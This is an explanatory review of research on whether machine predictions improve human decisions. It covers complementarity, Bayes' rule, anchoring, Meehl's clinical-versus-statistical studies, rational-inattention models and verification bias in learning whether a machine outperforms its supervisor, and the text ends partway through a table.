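# Does Machine Input Improve Human Decisions? Models and Evidence on Limited Attention, Anchoring and Knowing Which Is Better

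## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In machine-assisted decision-making, a person sees a computer's prediction, score or recommendation before making a choice. Doctors get this help when reading scans, judges when setting bail, and managers when sifting job applications. Researchers study whether people decide better with the help than without it, which even an accurate machine does not guarantee.

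A doctor has examined a patient with a suspicious lump and must decide whether to order a biopsy, which removes a little tissue for testing. Her screen shows a risk score that a program has computed from the scan and the medical history. The doctor is the *decision-maker*, the person who makes the final choice with or without a machine's help. The score is the *machine input*, which is any prediction, score, recommendation or answer that a machine gives a person before the final choice. If the program recommends a biopsy and the doctor declines to order one, her decision is an *override*.

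### Person alone, machine alone, person with machine

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the program is worth having. It could measure how well the doctor does alone, how well the program does alone (with a biopsy for every patient above a fixed score), and how well the doctor does after seeing the score. People often confuse these measurements. A finding that the program beats doctors concerns only the first two, so it doesn't show how well doctors do when they see the score.

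*Augmentation* means that the person with the machine does better than the person alone. *Complementarity* asks for more: the person with the machine must do better than the person alone and also better than the machine alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of average loss, a number that grows with the size and frequency of errors. If L(P), L(M) and L(PM) stand for the losses of the person, the machine and the person with the machine, then

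- augmentation holds when L(PM) < L(P);
- complementarity holds when L(PM) < min{L(P), L(M)}.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls complementarity "synergy". *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses "impairment" for cases where the machine's help leaves the person worse off than before.

An example that Vaccaro and colleagues take from earlier work shows that people working with a machine can meet one standard but not the other. The experimenters changed only the task and kept the interface, the participant pool and the machine's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the machine alone 73%, and people with the machine 69%. This was augmentation, because people did 14 points better with the machine than without it, but not complementarity,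 because they did 4 points worse than the machine alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine alone 73%, and people with the machine 90%, which meets both standards.

A decision-maker can follow the machine when it is wrong, which is *over-reliance*, or reject it when it is right, which is *under-reliance*. In the hotel figures, people working with the machine finished 4 points below the machine alone, so they must have rejected more of its right answers than they corrected of its wrong ones. This shortfall is common. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

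Which standard the hospital should apply depends on whether it could let the program decide alone. If law, ethics or safety rules that out, the choice is between a doctor with the score and a doctor without it, and augmentation is the right test, as Vaccaro and colleagues note. If the hospital is free to hand the decision over, augmentation is too easy a test. A mediocre doctor who copies an excellent program half the time will improve, but her patients would do better still if she copied it every time. The hospital should then ask for complementarity, because if the doctor and the program together are no more accurate than the better of the two alone, accuracy gives no reason to keep both.

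Ferrario and colleagues describe several limitations of complementarity. It is a relative standard, so a doctor who is right 50% of the time and a program that is right 55% of the time meet it if together they are right 58% of the time, though no patient should be content with that. Nobody can compute it until the correct answer is known, so it cannot guide the doctor on the patient in front of her. Accuracy can rise across all patients while falling for one group of them. The definition also leaves out the extra time spent on each patient and any confusion over who is responsible for a mistake.

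### Two kinds of error, and Bayes' rule

So far "better" has meant fewer mistakes, but the doctor can make two kinds, and they do very different harm. A *false positive* is saying yes when the truth is no, here ordering a biopsy for a patient without cancer. A *false negative* is saying no when the truth is yes, here sending home a patient with cancer. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that a test or a person flags, and *specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that they leave unflagged. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that have the condition.

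In this invented example, a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer (a prevalence of 5%).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the patient | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Program does not flag the patient | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In the first row, 45 of the 140 patients whom the program flags have cancer, so a flagged patient has a 32% chance of having it. Many people would say 90%, because that is how often the program catches a cancer. The chance is lower because healthy patients so outnumber sick ones that even a small rate of false alarms among them produces more false alarms than true ones.

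Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. It starts from a *prior belief*, the probability that the decision-maker gives to a state of the world before looking at the case, and turns it into a probability that takes the new evidence into account:

P(cancer, given a flag) = (sensitivity × prior) / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)]

With a prior of 5%, this is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32% again. If the program does not flag the patient, the probability falls to 5 in 860, or about 0.6%.

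In the medical example that Amin and colleagues use, the prior is the prevalence of the disease in the population. A real doctor's prior can differ from the prevalence, and then she will misinterpret even an accurate machine's output. Suppose she moves to a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have cancer. A flag from the same program now means that a patient has a 79% chance of having cancer. If she keeps her old prior of 5%, she will put that chance at only about one in three.

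Whether to order a biopsy depends on both the probability of cancer and the harm each kind of error does. Suppose a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, and count the harm of a needless biopsy as 1. At a probability p of cancer, skipping the biopsy does an average harm of 9p and ordering it does 1 − p, so the doctor should order one whenever p exceeds 10%. If she knew only the prevalence of 5%, she would order none and miss all 50 cancers in 1,000 patients, for a total harm of 450. If she follows the program's flags, she misses 5 cancers and orders 95 needless biopsies, for a total harm of 140. An evaluation that reported accuracy alone would wrongly rank never ordering a biopsy, which is right for 950 of the patients, above following the program, which is right for only 900.

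### Anchoring, and how it differs from taking good advice

A doctor who applied Bayes' rule without error could not, on average, make worse decisions after seeing an informative score, because she could always ignore it. Amin and colleagues use this ideal as a benchmark and ask what happens when people fall short of it. One of the best-known ways people fall short is *anchoring*.

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether a quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated it. The median estimate of that percentage was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people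 for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

Anchoring is a pull towards a value seen earlier that is stronger than the information in that value justifies. A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards its number was anchoring. Some movement towards a risk score is justified, because the score is informative about the patient. The doctor who goes from 5% to 32% after a flag has moved by the right amount; if she goes to 60%, she has moved too far. A researcher who observes only that doctors' estimates shift towards the machine's output has therefore not found anchoring, and must first work out how large a shift the output warranted. Even an excessive shift may not be anchoring, since a doctor who believes the program is more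 accurate than it is would also overshoot.

Decision-makers can also produce the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards far too little. By the same mechanism, a doctor who forms a firm impression before she sees the machine's score may anchor on that impression and give an accurate score too little weight. So anchoring can produce under-reliance as well as over-reliance, depending on which value comes first.

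### The older contest between experts and formulas

The debate over machines and experts began with a narrower question. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared the forecasts professionals make in their heads with those of a fixed statistical rule, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a student would pass. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the first such comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parole cases in Illinois. His crude rule counted how many of 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who also judged parole prospects were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse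 at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided.

By the time Meehl's book appeared, there were about 20 such comparisons, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the professionals. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new college students' grades using an interview and a thick file of test results and personal details. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record was as accurate for women and more accurate for men. Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies. They counted one method as better only if the gap was at least roughly that between 50% and 60% correct. The statistical method was better in 64 studies, the professionals were better in 8, and the other 64 were about even.

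Why should the result be so lopsided? 

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that how forecasts are compared nearly determines which one wins. In any group of cases that look identical in the data, some fraction q had the outcome. Anyone who predicts from those data alone must give every case in the group the same forecast, and the forecast with the best average score depends only on q (under squared error, it is q itself). A rule that estimates q well from past cases is therefore very hard to beat on average.

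The argument is sound but applies only when the professional has the same data as the rule. In most of Grove and Meehl's 136 studies, the professionals had more data, so they could have outperformed the rule. They rarely did, which suggests that they combined the facts badly or gave too much weight to the extra ones.

Meehl knew that extra facts could matter. In his famous example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would be right to disregard the table. The leg is *private information*, a relevant fact available to the person but not to the machine. Such information is the best reason to keep a person in the decision. Meehl argued that someone should count how often professionals are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception, and that we should ignore them if they still do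 worse than the table.

These studies compared two forecasts, scored separately, to see which was more accurate. Grove and Meehl objected to professionals who said that they used both methods, because if the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school must still either admit or reject. That is true, but it leaves out the committee that reads the equation's forecast before deciding. Its decisions may be better or worse than both forecasts, and scoring the two forecasts separately can't show which.

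The first question is whether machine input improves the decision-maker's choices. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) studies this with a model of a person whose attention is limited. The second question is whether the decision-maker can tell if the machine is better than they are. Meehl's remedy of keeping count assumes that the outcomes become known, but a doctor who orders no biopsy may never learn whether the patient had cancer. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) examines what someone in that position can find out.

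## Theory: what accurate machine input does to a person with limited attention

Boyacı and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2024; online 2023; working paper 2020) model a decision-maker who reasons without bias or error but for whom attention takes effort. They prove that accurate machine input never makes her less accurate overall, but that it can make her wrongly say yes more often and can make her work harder.

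### A decision that depends on two facts

In an invented example, a manager is hiring for a shop, and an applicant is suited to the work only if she has the right training and is good with customers. In the model's terms, the state is *good* if both pieces of information are positive and *bad* otherwise. The machine reports the first piece, the training, without error, and the manager takes in the report without effort. The manager can also study both pieces herself, but that takes attention. She then accepts or rejects the applicant. A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, so her average payoff, before subtracting her effort, is the share of applicants she judges correctly.

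Suppose 240 people apply, 100 of them have the training, and 60 of those 100 are suited. The manager's prior probability that any one applicant is suited is 60/240, or 0.25. If the machine reports no training, the applicant cannot be suited and the probability drops to 0. If it reports training, the probability rises to 60/100, or 0.6. The machine's reports are always accurate, but after a positive one the manager still doesn't know the second fact.

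### What attention costs

To put a price on attention, the model needs a measure of how unsure a person is. *Entropy* is such a measure. For someone who gives probability μ to the good state, it is

H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ)

Entropy is 0 when the manager is certain either way and highest, at 0.693, when her belief is 50:50. It is 0.562 at her prior of 0.25 and 0.673 at 0.6, her belief after a positive report. So a positive report leaves her less sure of the right answer than she was before.

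*Rational inattention*, a theory that goes back to the economist Christopher Sims, treats learning as something a person buys. In the summary given by *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), she maximises her expected payoff minus the mental cost of learning, and that cost depends on how far her entropy falls. In the model of Boyacı and colleagues,

cost of attention = λ × (entropy before studying − expected entropy after studying)

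The *information cost* λ is the mental effort each unit of information takes, and it rises when the manager is hurried or doing several things at once. At λ = 1, removing all doubt about a 50:50 case would take effort equivalent to 0.693, more than the 0.5 she would gain by being certainly right instead of guessing. She therefore settles for less than certainty. In the theory, she can choose to learn anything. She can skim a file for reasons to reject, read a little further, or stop at any degree of confidence, and her effort depends only on how much doubt she removes.

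Suppose she starts at 50:50 and studies until she gives probability q to whichever answer she chooses. Each small rise in q raises her accuracy by the same amount. The effort it takes is λ ln(q/(1 − q)) times that amount, which keeps growing as she nears certainty. She stops when the effort for a further rise equals the gain, at q/(1 − q) = e^(1/λ). With λ = 1, she stops at odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73.1% sure.

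Boyacı and colleagues, using a general formula by the economists Matějka and McKay, show that she aims for the same confidence from other starting points. This gives two thresholds:

- below 1/(e^(1/λ) + 1), she says no without looking;
- above e^(1/λ)/(e^(1/λ) + 1), she says yes without looking.

At λ = 1 the thresholds are 0.269 and 0.731. If her starting belief μ is between them, she studies the case until her belief reaches one of them, then answers yes at the upper threshold or no at the lower one. Her later beliefs must average to μ, so the chance that she says yes is (μ − lower threshold)/(upper threshold − lower threshold). If she starts at 0.6, that chance is 72%. Her accuracy is 73.1% wherever in this range she starts. As λ rises, both thresholds move closer to 0.5, and she decides more cases without studying them.

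### Why overall accuracy never falls

At λ = 1, a graph of the manager's accuracy against her starting belief falls in a straight line from 100% at a belief of 0 to 73.1% at 0.269, stays flat until 0.731, and rises back to 100% at a belief of 1. The curve is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it.

Machine input replaces one belief with two. The manager's 0.25 becomes 0 for the 140 applicants without training and 0.6 for the 100 with it, and the average over all 240 is still 0.25. Her expected accuracy with the machine is therefore the height, at 0.25, of the straight line that joins the curve's points at 0 and 0.6. Because the curve is convex, that line cannot be lower than the curve. This is a case of Jensen's inequality:

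A(μ) ≤ (1 − μ/μ⁺) × A(0) + (μ/μ⁺) × A(μ⁺)

A is accuracy, μ⁺ is the belief after a positive report, and μ/μ⁺ is the share of reports that are positive. For the manager, the left side is 75% and the right side is 88.8%. Her payoff net of effort is also convex, so the reports cannot make her worse off by that measure either.

The guarantee can hold even if the machine changes none of the manager's decisions. If a positive report raised her belief only from 0.1 to 0.2, it would still be below the lower threshold, and she would reject everyone, as she would without the machine.

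### Fewer mistakes, but more of one kind

At λ = 1, the manager's prior of 0.25 is just below the lower threshold, so without the machine she finds no application worth studying and rejects all 240. She is right about 180 of them, or 75%. She has no false positives, but she rejects all 60 suited applicants.

With the machine, she correctly rejects all 140 applicants who lack training. The other 100 now have a 0.6 chance of being suited, which makes them worth studying. She accepts about 72, of whom about 19 are unsuited, and rejects about 28, of whom about 8 are suited. As shares of all 240 cases, that is 88.8% correct, 8.0% false positives and 3.2% false negatives. After subtracting about 0.038 per applicant for the attention she uses, her payoff still rises from 0.750 to 0.850. But she also hires more unsuited applicants than she did without the machine, so an inspector who counted only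 those hires would conclude that the machine had done harm.

Machine input never increases false negatives in this basic model. A negative report is conclusive, so saying no after one is never a mistake, and a positive report can only make the manager more inclined to say yes.

Accurate machine input can raise or lower false positives. They rise when a manager who would have rejected everyone unseen begins to accept a few applicants. They also rise when her belief lies between the thresholds both before and after a positive report, because she accepts more applicants and her acceptances are no more reliable than before. A stronger report can push her belief past the upper threshold, where she stops studying applicants and accepts everyone the machine passes. With λ = 1 and a belief of 0.8 after a positive report, this raises false positives if her prior was below about 0.47 and lowers them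 if it was higher. If she would have accepted everyone without the machine, false positives can only fall. For example, if her prior is 0.8 and a positive report raises it to 0.9, they fall from 20% of cases to 8.9%.

A change in the mix of errors, like the one among tennis umpires after electronic review was introduced, therefore does not by itself show that anyone reasoned badly.

### When the machine makes more work

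One might expect accurate help to save effort, and often it does. The manager no longer has to study anyone without the training. But each applicant who has it becomes a harder case, because her belief moves from 0.25, a fairly confident no, to 0.6, close to a toss-up. Which effect is larger depends on her information cost. The formulas in the electronic companion to the article by Boyacı and colleagues give these figures for the same 240 applicants:

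| λ | Manager | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | alone | 88.1% | 2.0% | 9.9% | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | with machine | 95.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.064 |
| 1 | alone | 75.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 1 | with machine | 88.8% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 0.038 |
| 3 | alone | 75.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 3 | with machine | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 0 |

Without the machine, a manager with time to spare (λ = 0.5) would study every application; with it, she studies fewer than half. At λ = 1 she would give up on all of them without the machine, but with it she studies 100. The machine reduces her effort when λ is below about 0.68 and increases it when λ is between about 0.68 and 2.47. Within that range, she would study applications even without the machine until λ reaches about 0.91, and above that she studies them only with it. Beyond about 2.47 even a belief of 0.6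 is not worth checking, so she follows every positive report without studying any applications.

Boyacı and colleagues conclude that the machine adds effort when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. The last two rows of the table show that this holds only up to a point, since someone stretched far enough stops checking altogether. The machine also adds effort only if a positive report leaves the person less certain than she was. Had the manager's prior been 0.45, a rise to 0.6 would have made her slightly surer of the answer, and the machine could not have added to her effort at any λ. Still, an employer who buys a program to relieve overstretched staff may get better decisions without reducing the staff's effort.

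### Unequal stakes, an unreliable machine and a third answer

The basic model counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In the companion, Boyacı and colleagues let δ be the value of getting a bad case right, where getting a good case right is worth 1. If δ is 1.5, so that wrong hires matter more, the thresholds at λ = 1 move up to about 0.31 and 0.85. If δ is 0.5, they move down to about 0.19 and 0.51. The more a false positive matters, the wider the range of beliefs over which the machine increases false positives. This is because a manager who especially wants to avoid wrong hires rejects almost everyone when she decides alone, so she makes very few false positives until the machine's input leads her to accept some applicants.

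The basic model also assumes that she believes the machine. Boyacı and colleagues represent mistrust with a number γ between 0 and 1. After each report, her belief moves only a fraction γ of the way from her prior to where it would go if she fully trusted the machine. They find that accuracy still never falls, whatever the level of trust, but false negatives can now rise if she strongly expected the good state. She no longer treats a negative report as conclusive, so she studies the case and sometimes rejects someone she would otherwise have accepted and who she believes may be suited. This calculation uses her own mistrustful beliefs, however. The extra false negatives are real only if the machine is sometimes wrong about the training, because otherwise nobody it fails is suited and rejecting them is never a false negative.

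The same formulas apply to an accurate machine. Suppose 80% of applicants are suited, and the machine wrongly fails 10% of them and wrongly passes 10% of the rest. At λ = 1, the manager alone accepts everyone and is right 80% of the time. With the machine, she accepts those it passes and studies the others, and is right 91% of the time overall. But she now rejects suited applicants in 6.4% of all cases, whereas before she rejected none. Because overall accuracy cannot fall, wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances cannot both rise.

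With a third possible answer, machine input can increase both false positives and false negatives. Boyacı and colleagues add a middle state, in which exactly one of the two facts is positive, and a matching answer, "inconclusive". With λ = 1, a 60% prior for the middle state and 20% for each of the others, the person alone always answers "inconclusive" and is right in 60% of cases. The machine's report rules out one of the other two states and leaves a 40:60 choice that is worth studying, so her accuracy rises to 73.1%. False positives and false negatives each rise from zero to 3.8% of cases, while wrong "inconclusive" answers fall from 40% to 19.3%.

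### Attention that comes in fixed amounts

In all these versions the person can acquire exactly as much information as she wants. Real checks, such as a reference call, a second interview or a biopsy, often provide a fixed amount. Boyacı and colleagues examine this case in the last appendix of their companion, and their guarantee no longer holds.

The person in this model can learn only by running a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. She can repeat it as often as she likes, but each run reduces her payoff by 0.1, where a correct answer is worth 1. If she starts at 50:50, she runs the test once, follows the result and is right 70% of the time. Suppose an accurate machine first gives her a free report. In one case out of six, the report shows that the answer is no. In the other five, it raises her probability of yes to 60%. Running the test would then raise her accuracy to 70%,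 but the 0.1 reduction would cancel the gain, so she skips it and says yes. Her overall accuracy falls from 70% to 66.7% (1/6 × 100% + 5/6 × 60%).

At a belief of exactly 0.6, she is indifferent between testing and stopping, so whether her accuracy falls depends on how she breaks the tie. At 0.61 she strictly prefers to stop, and her accuracy is 68.0%, still below 70%. She is better off in both versions because she is spared the test. The loss falls on whoever depends on the decision without doing the checking, such as her employer.

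Someone who is already 61% sure behaves sensibly when she skips a further check, if avoiding it is worth a tenth as much to her as a right answer. Boyacı and colleagues therefore seem too quick to call a model with this prediction "not credible, at least in our view", which they give as a reason to prefer rational inattention. When people check using a few fixed procedures, the appendix model may describe them better than the main model does.

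### Advice that ends the search

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) points out that few researchers have applied rational inattention to machine advice. The closest successor to Boyacı and colleagues' work is *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), which keeps the assumption that attention is freely adjustable and examines how far the guarantee extends. It measures decision quality by the payoff from the final choice, before subtracting effort. With two states, accurate advice never lowers decision quality, whatever the number of actions, the stakes or the level of λ. The result holds for a broad family of attention costs that includes entropy.

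It can fail with three states. In their example, a treatment is worth 3 to the 10% of patients with severe disease and 1 to the 30% with mild disease, but does 3 units of harm to the 60% with a contraindication. At λ = 1, a doctor working alone studies each patient and treats 86% of the severe cases, 44% of the mild ones and about 1% of those with a contraindication, for an average benefit of 0.364 per patient.

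Then a machine identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients at once. Among the others, one in three is mild and two in three have the contraindication. At those odds, studying them further is not worth the effort, so she treats none of them. The average benefit falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. Severe patients do better and she no longer harms anyone, but mild patients, who had accounted for 0.133 of the average benefit, now get nothing. Her own payoff, after subtracting effort, more than doubles from 0.120 to 0.300, so she is better off with the machine.

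The third answer in Boyacı and colleagues' extension did no such damage because each state had its own correct answer and all correct answers were worth the same. Chen and colleagues prove that, under entropy costs, accurate machine input cannot lower decision quality when these conditions hold, however many states there are. If the correct answers differ in value, the guarantee holds only for up to three states. Their counterexample has four states, which are three urgent categories of patient and one routine category. When a report indicates that the routine category is more likely, the person sorts most cases into it and looks less hard for the urgent ones. Decision quality falls by less than 1%.

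Chen and colleagues built these examples to show that harm is possible. The losses remain when the numbers change slightly, but the examples are not evidence of how often such cases arise in practice.

Chen and colleagues also show that a better machine can do more harm than a worse one. In one example, a person chooses between two risky actions and a safe one. Without advice, her average payoff is 5.36. A report that resolves about a fifth of her uncertainty lowers it to 4.42, because in half of cases she now almost always chooses the safe action. A report that resolved all of her uncertainty would raise her payoff to 5.72.

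The models so far assume that reading the machine's output takes no effort. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) instead assumes that each unit of information a person extracts from a prediction takes effort. She can also ignore the prediction and act on her prior. Chen and colleagues prove that making the output easier to read can lower decision quality. If reading the advice takes more effort than finding things out for herself, she leaves it unread and searches as she did before. If reading it takes no effort, she reads it and may stop searching. Between these extremes, she may learn little from the advice and still search less. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) reaches a related result. When a person cannot interpret how an AI works, she may see more value in examining the case further, and doing so makes her decision more accurate.

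### Models in which people stop checking

Other models describe effort more crudely, as an amount of work the person puts in or doesn't. In the basic version of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a worker tops up the machine's contribution until the total reaches a fixed level, so more help means less effort and output never falls. This worker resembles the manager who studies each doubtful case to the same 73.1%. The pattern no longer holds if the worker's skill can change or the machine is unreliable.

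*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives the person a starker choice: solve the problem herself or accept the machine's answer. If a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β and solving the problem takes effort λ (here a flat charge, and γ here is a reward instead of a level of trust), she accepts the machine's answer whenever

P(machine right) > P(person right) − λ/(γ + β)

With γ and β both equal to 1 and an effort of 0.1, she follows the machine even if she would be up to 5 percentage points more accurate herself. She over-relies on it despite knowing exactly how accurate both of them are. In Boyacı and colleagues' model, she could make a small effort to become a little more certain, but here she must do all the work or none.

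When a person is paid only for accuracy, improving the machine weakens her incentive to check it. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a person checks the machine's output and catches a larger share of its errors the harder she tries. If the machine errs in 10% of cases and she catches half the errors, her checking adds 5 points of accuracy. If it errs in 0.2% of cases, the same checking adds a tenth of a point, so an accuracy bonus would have to be 50 times as large to motivate the same effort. The paper proves that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping her checking at all grows without limit as the machine's error rate approaches zero.

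If a person stops checking because the machine has become more accurate, the final error rate can rise or fall, depending on how much the machine has improved. Suppose the machine's error rate was 10%, and checking brought the final rate down to 5%. If the machine improves to 6% and the person stops checking, the final rate rises to 6%. If it improves to 2%, the final rate falls to 2% even without checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues from a model and an experiment with recruiters that an organisation may sometimes get the best joint results from a less accurate machine, depending on its staff's skill and effort.

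### Why anchoring lies outside these models

The manager's belief after a positive report is exactly 0.6, because 60 of the 100 applicants with training are suited. The proof that accuracy never falls depends on this, because Jensen's inequality applies only if her beliefs of 0 and 0.6, weighted by how often each report occurs, average to her prior. Anchoring on the machine's report would push her belief above 0.6, and the proof would no longer apply. The mistrust parameter cannot represent this, because it can only reduce how far she moves towards the machine. The model also cannot represent anchoring on an irrelevant number, such as the one on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, because that number would not change the manager's belief.

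Overshooting can make the manager less accurate than she would be with no machine, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose half of the applicants are suited, a positive report should raise her belief to 0.6, and λ is 1. Alone, she is right 73.1% of the time. With the machine, she is right 77.6% of the time if she updates correctly. If a positive report instead raises her belief to 0.75, she crosses the upper threshold, stops studying and accepts everyone with a positive report. She is then right only 66.7% of the time. The same would happen if her belief rose to 0.75 because she overrated the machine.

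In a task with two states, a fall in decision quality after accurate input means that people either misjudged the input or could not adjust their attention freely. The fall alone does not show which. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) use a method that allows for both biased beliefs and reduced effort without specifying how people think. They found both in an online fact-checking task. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but they also moved too little towards its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this second result more to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement than to doubts about the AI.

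## Theory: why a supervisor may never learn whether the machine is better

The hiring manager in the last section knew how accurate the machine was, or at least held a fixed opinion about it. People who start using a new machine usually have to learn how good it is from experience. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, published online in 2023 and in the January 2026 issue of *Management Science*) shows that people may never learn whether the machine is better than they are if they learn only from the cases in which they act.

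### The supervisor's problem

A doctor supervises a program that reads scans. The program either flags a patient for cancer or clears them, and the doctor forms her own yes-or-no opinion. She then decides whether to order a biopsy. The program is either better than she is or worse, and its quality never changes. She doesn't know which, and her belief b is the probability she assigns to its being better. She does know the prevalence of cancer, her own accuracy and how accurate the program would be in either case, so her task is easier than a real doctor's.

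For each patient, she uses Bayes' rule to combine the two opinions with b, and she orders a biopsy if the resulting probability of cancer reaches a fixed threshold. Because the stakes are high, she does what is best for each patient and never orders a biopsy merely to test the program. When she and the program disagreed, she would follow the program if she were sure it was better and her own opinion if she were sure it was worse.

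A biopsy shows her whether the program was right. Without one, she doesn't find out and leaves b unchanged. She therefore learns about the program only from cases where she acted, which is called *verification bias*. Similarly, banks see repayment only from borrowers they accepted, and courts see reoffending only among defendants they released.

### Trust as a running total

The doctor's belief b that the program is the better kind is easiest to follow as odds, b/(1 − b), so a belief of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. After each biopsy, she uses Bayes' rule to multiply her odds by the probability of the program's call if it is the better kind, divided by the probability of that call if it is the worse kind. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each biopsy adds a positive or negative amount to her *log-odds*, ln(b/(1 − b)), which are 0 when her belief is 50%.

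A total that moves by random steps is a *random walk*. Its long-run direction depends on its *drift*, the average step per patient. If the drift is always positive, the total grows without limit and her belief approaches 100%. If it is always negative, her belief approaches 0%.

Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 for the better program, 0.8 for the doctor and 0.7 for the worse program. The steps are then:

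| Program's call | Biopsy result | Ratio | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the patient | Cancer | 0.9/0.7 | +0.25 |
| Flags the patient | No cancer | 0.1/0.3 | −1.10 |
| Clears the patient | Cancer | 0.1/0.3 | −1.10 |
| Clears the patient | No cancer | 0.9/0.7 | +0.25 |

The supervisor is right to give an error more than four times as much weight as a correct call when judging which program is better, because the worse program makes errors three times as often as the better one, while the better program is correct only about 1.3 times as often as the worse one.

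Suppose also that the doctor's threshold for a biopsy equals the prevalence. At a prevalence of 20%, that is the right threshold if a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy. With these numbers, she follows the program when b is above 50% and her own opinion when it is below, because at 50% she expects the program to be right 80% of the time, as often as she is. With less symmetrical numbers, there would be a middle range of b in which she combines the two opinions. Depending on the numbers, she would order a biopsy only if both opinions point to cancer, or if either does.

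### Never listening, and never overruling

De Véricourt and Gurkan first work out what she would learn under two simpler rules.

Suppose she ignores the program's advice when she decides, but looks at it afterwards. At a prevalence of 20%, she orders biopsies for 320 of every 1,000 patients, and half of those 320 have cancer. The better program is right about 288 of them and wrong about 32, so her log-odds rise by about 37 (288 × 0.25 − 32 × 1.10, with the steps rounded here). The worse program is right about 224 and wrong about 96, so her log-odds fall by about 49. Either way she learns which program she has, and de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this holds at any prevalence. Her choice of whom to biopsy doesn't depend on the program's call, so she sees it succeed and fail on both flagged and cleared patients.

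Now suppose that she always follows the program's advice. She orders a biopsy only for the patients it flags, so she never learns whether it was right about the patients it cleared. Of 1,000 patients, the better program flags 260, of whom 180 have cancer and 80 don't. Her log-odds fall by about 43, and in time she becomes certain that a program that is right 90% of the time is worse than she is. The program also clears 740 patients, 720 of them correctly, but these don't raise her opinion of it. To keep her trust, it would need about 4.4 confirmed alarms for every false one, and it produces only 2.25.

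More cancers among the patients would mean more confirmed alarms and fewer false ones. The drift is zero at a prevalence p_B that solves

p_B × α_B × ln(α_B/α_W) = (1 − p_B) × (1 − β_B) × ln[(1 − β_W)/(1 − β_B)]

Here α is sensitivity, β is specificity, and the subscripts B and W stand for the better and the worse program. In the example p_B is about 0.33. The corresponding figure for the worse program, p_W, is about 0.65. It comes from the same equation, with α_W and 1 − β_W replacing α_B and 1 − β_B outside the logarithms. A doctor who always obeys will therefore conclude that any program is worse than she is if prevalence is below 33%, and that any program is better if prevalence is above 65%. She learns the truth only if prevalence is between these figures.

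These figures depend heavily on the false-alarm rates. If the better program raised false alarms for 1% of healthy patients and the worse one for 3%, with the same sensitivities as before, p_B would be about 5% (the doctor's own accuracy would still have to lie between those of the two programs). That is still far above the prevalence of most cancers in mass screening.

### A full cycle of trust and doubt

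The doctor in the main model obeys the program while she trusts it and relies on herself while she doesn't. So she learns in one way when b is high and in another when it is low. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this leads to the following outcomes, where the percentages are those of the example:

| Prevalence | If the program is better | If the program is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% (p_B) | Her belief swings for ever | She recognises it |
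| Between 33% and 65% | She recognises it | She recognises it |
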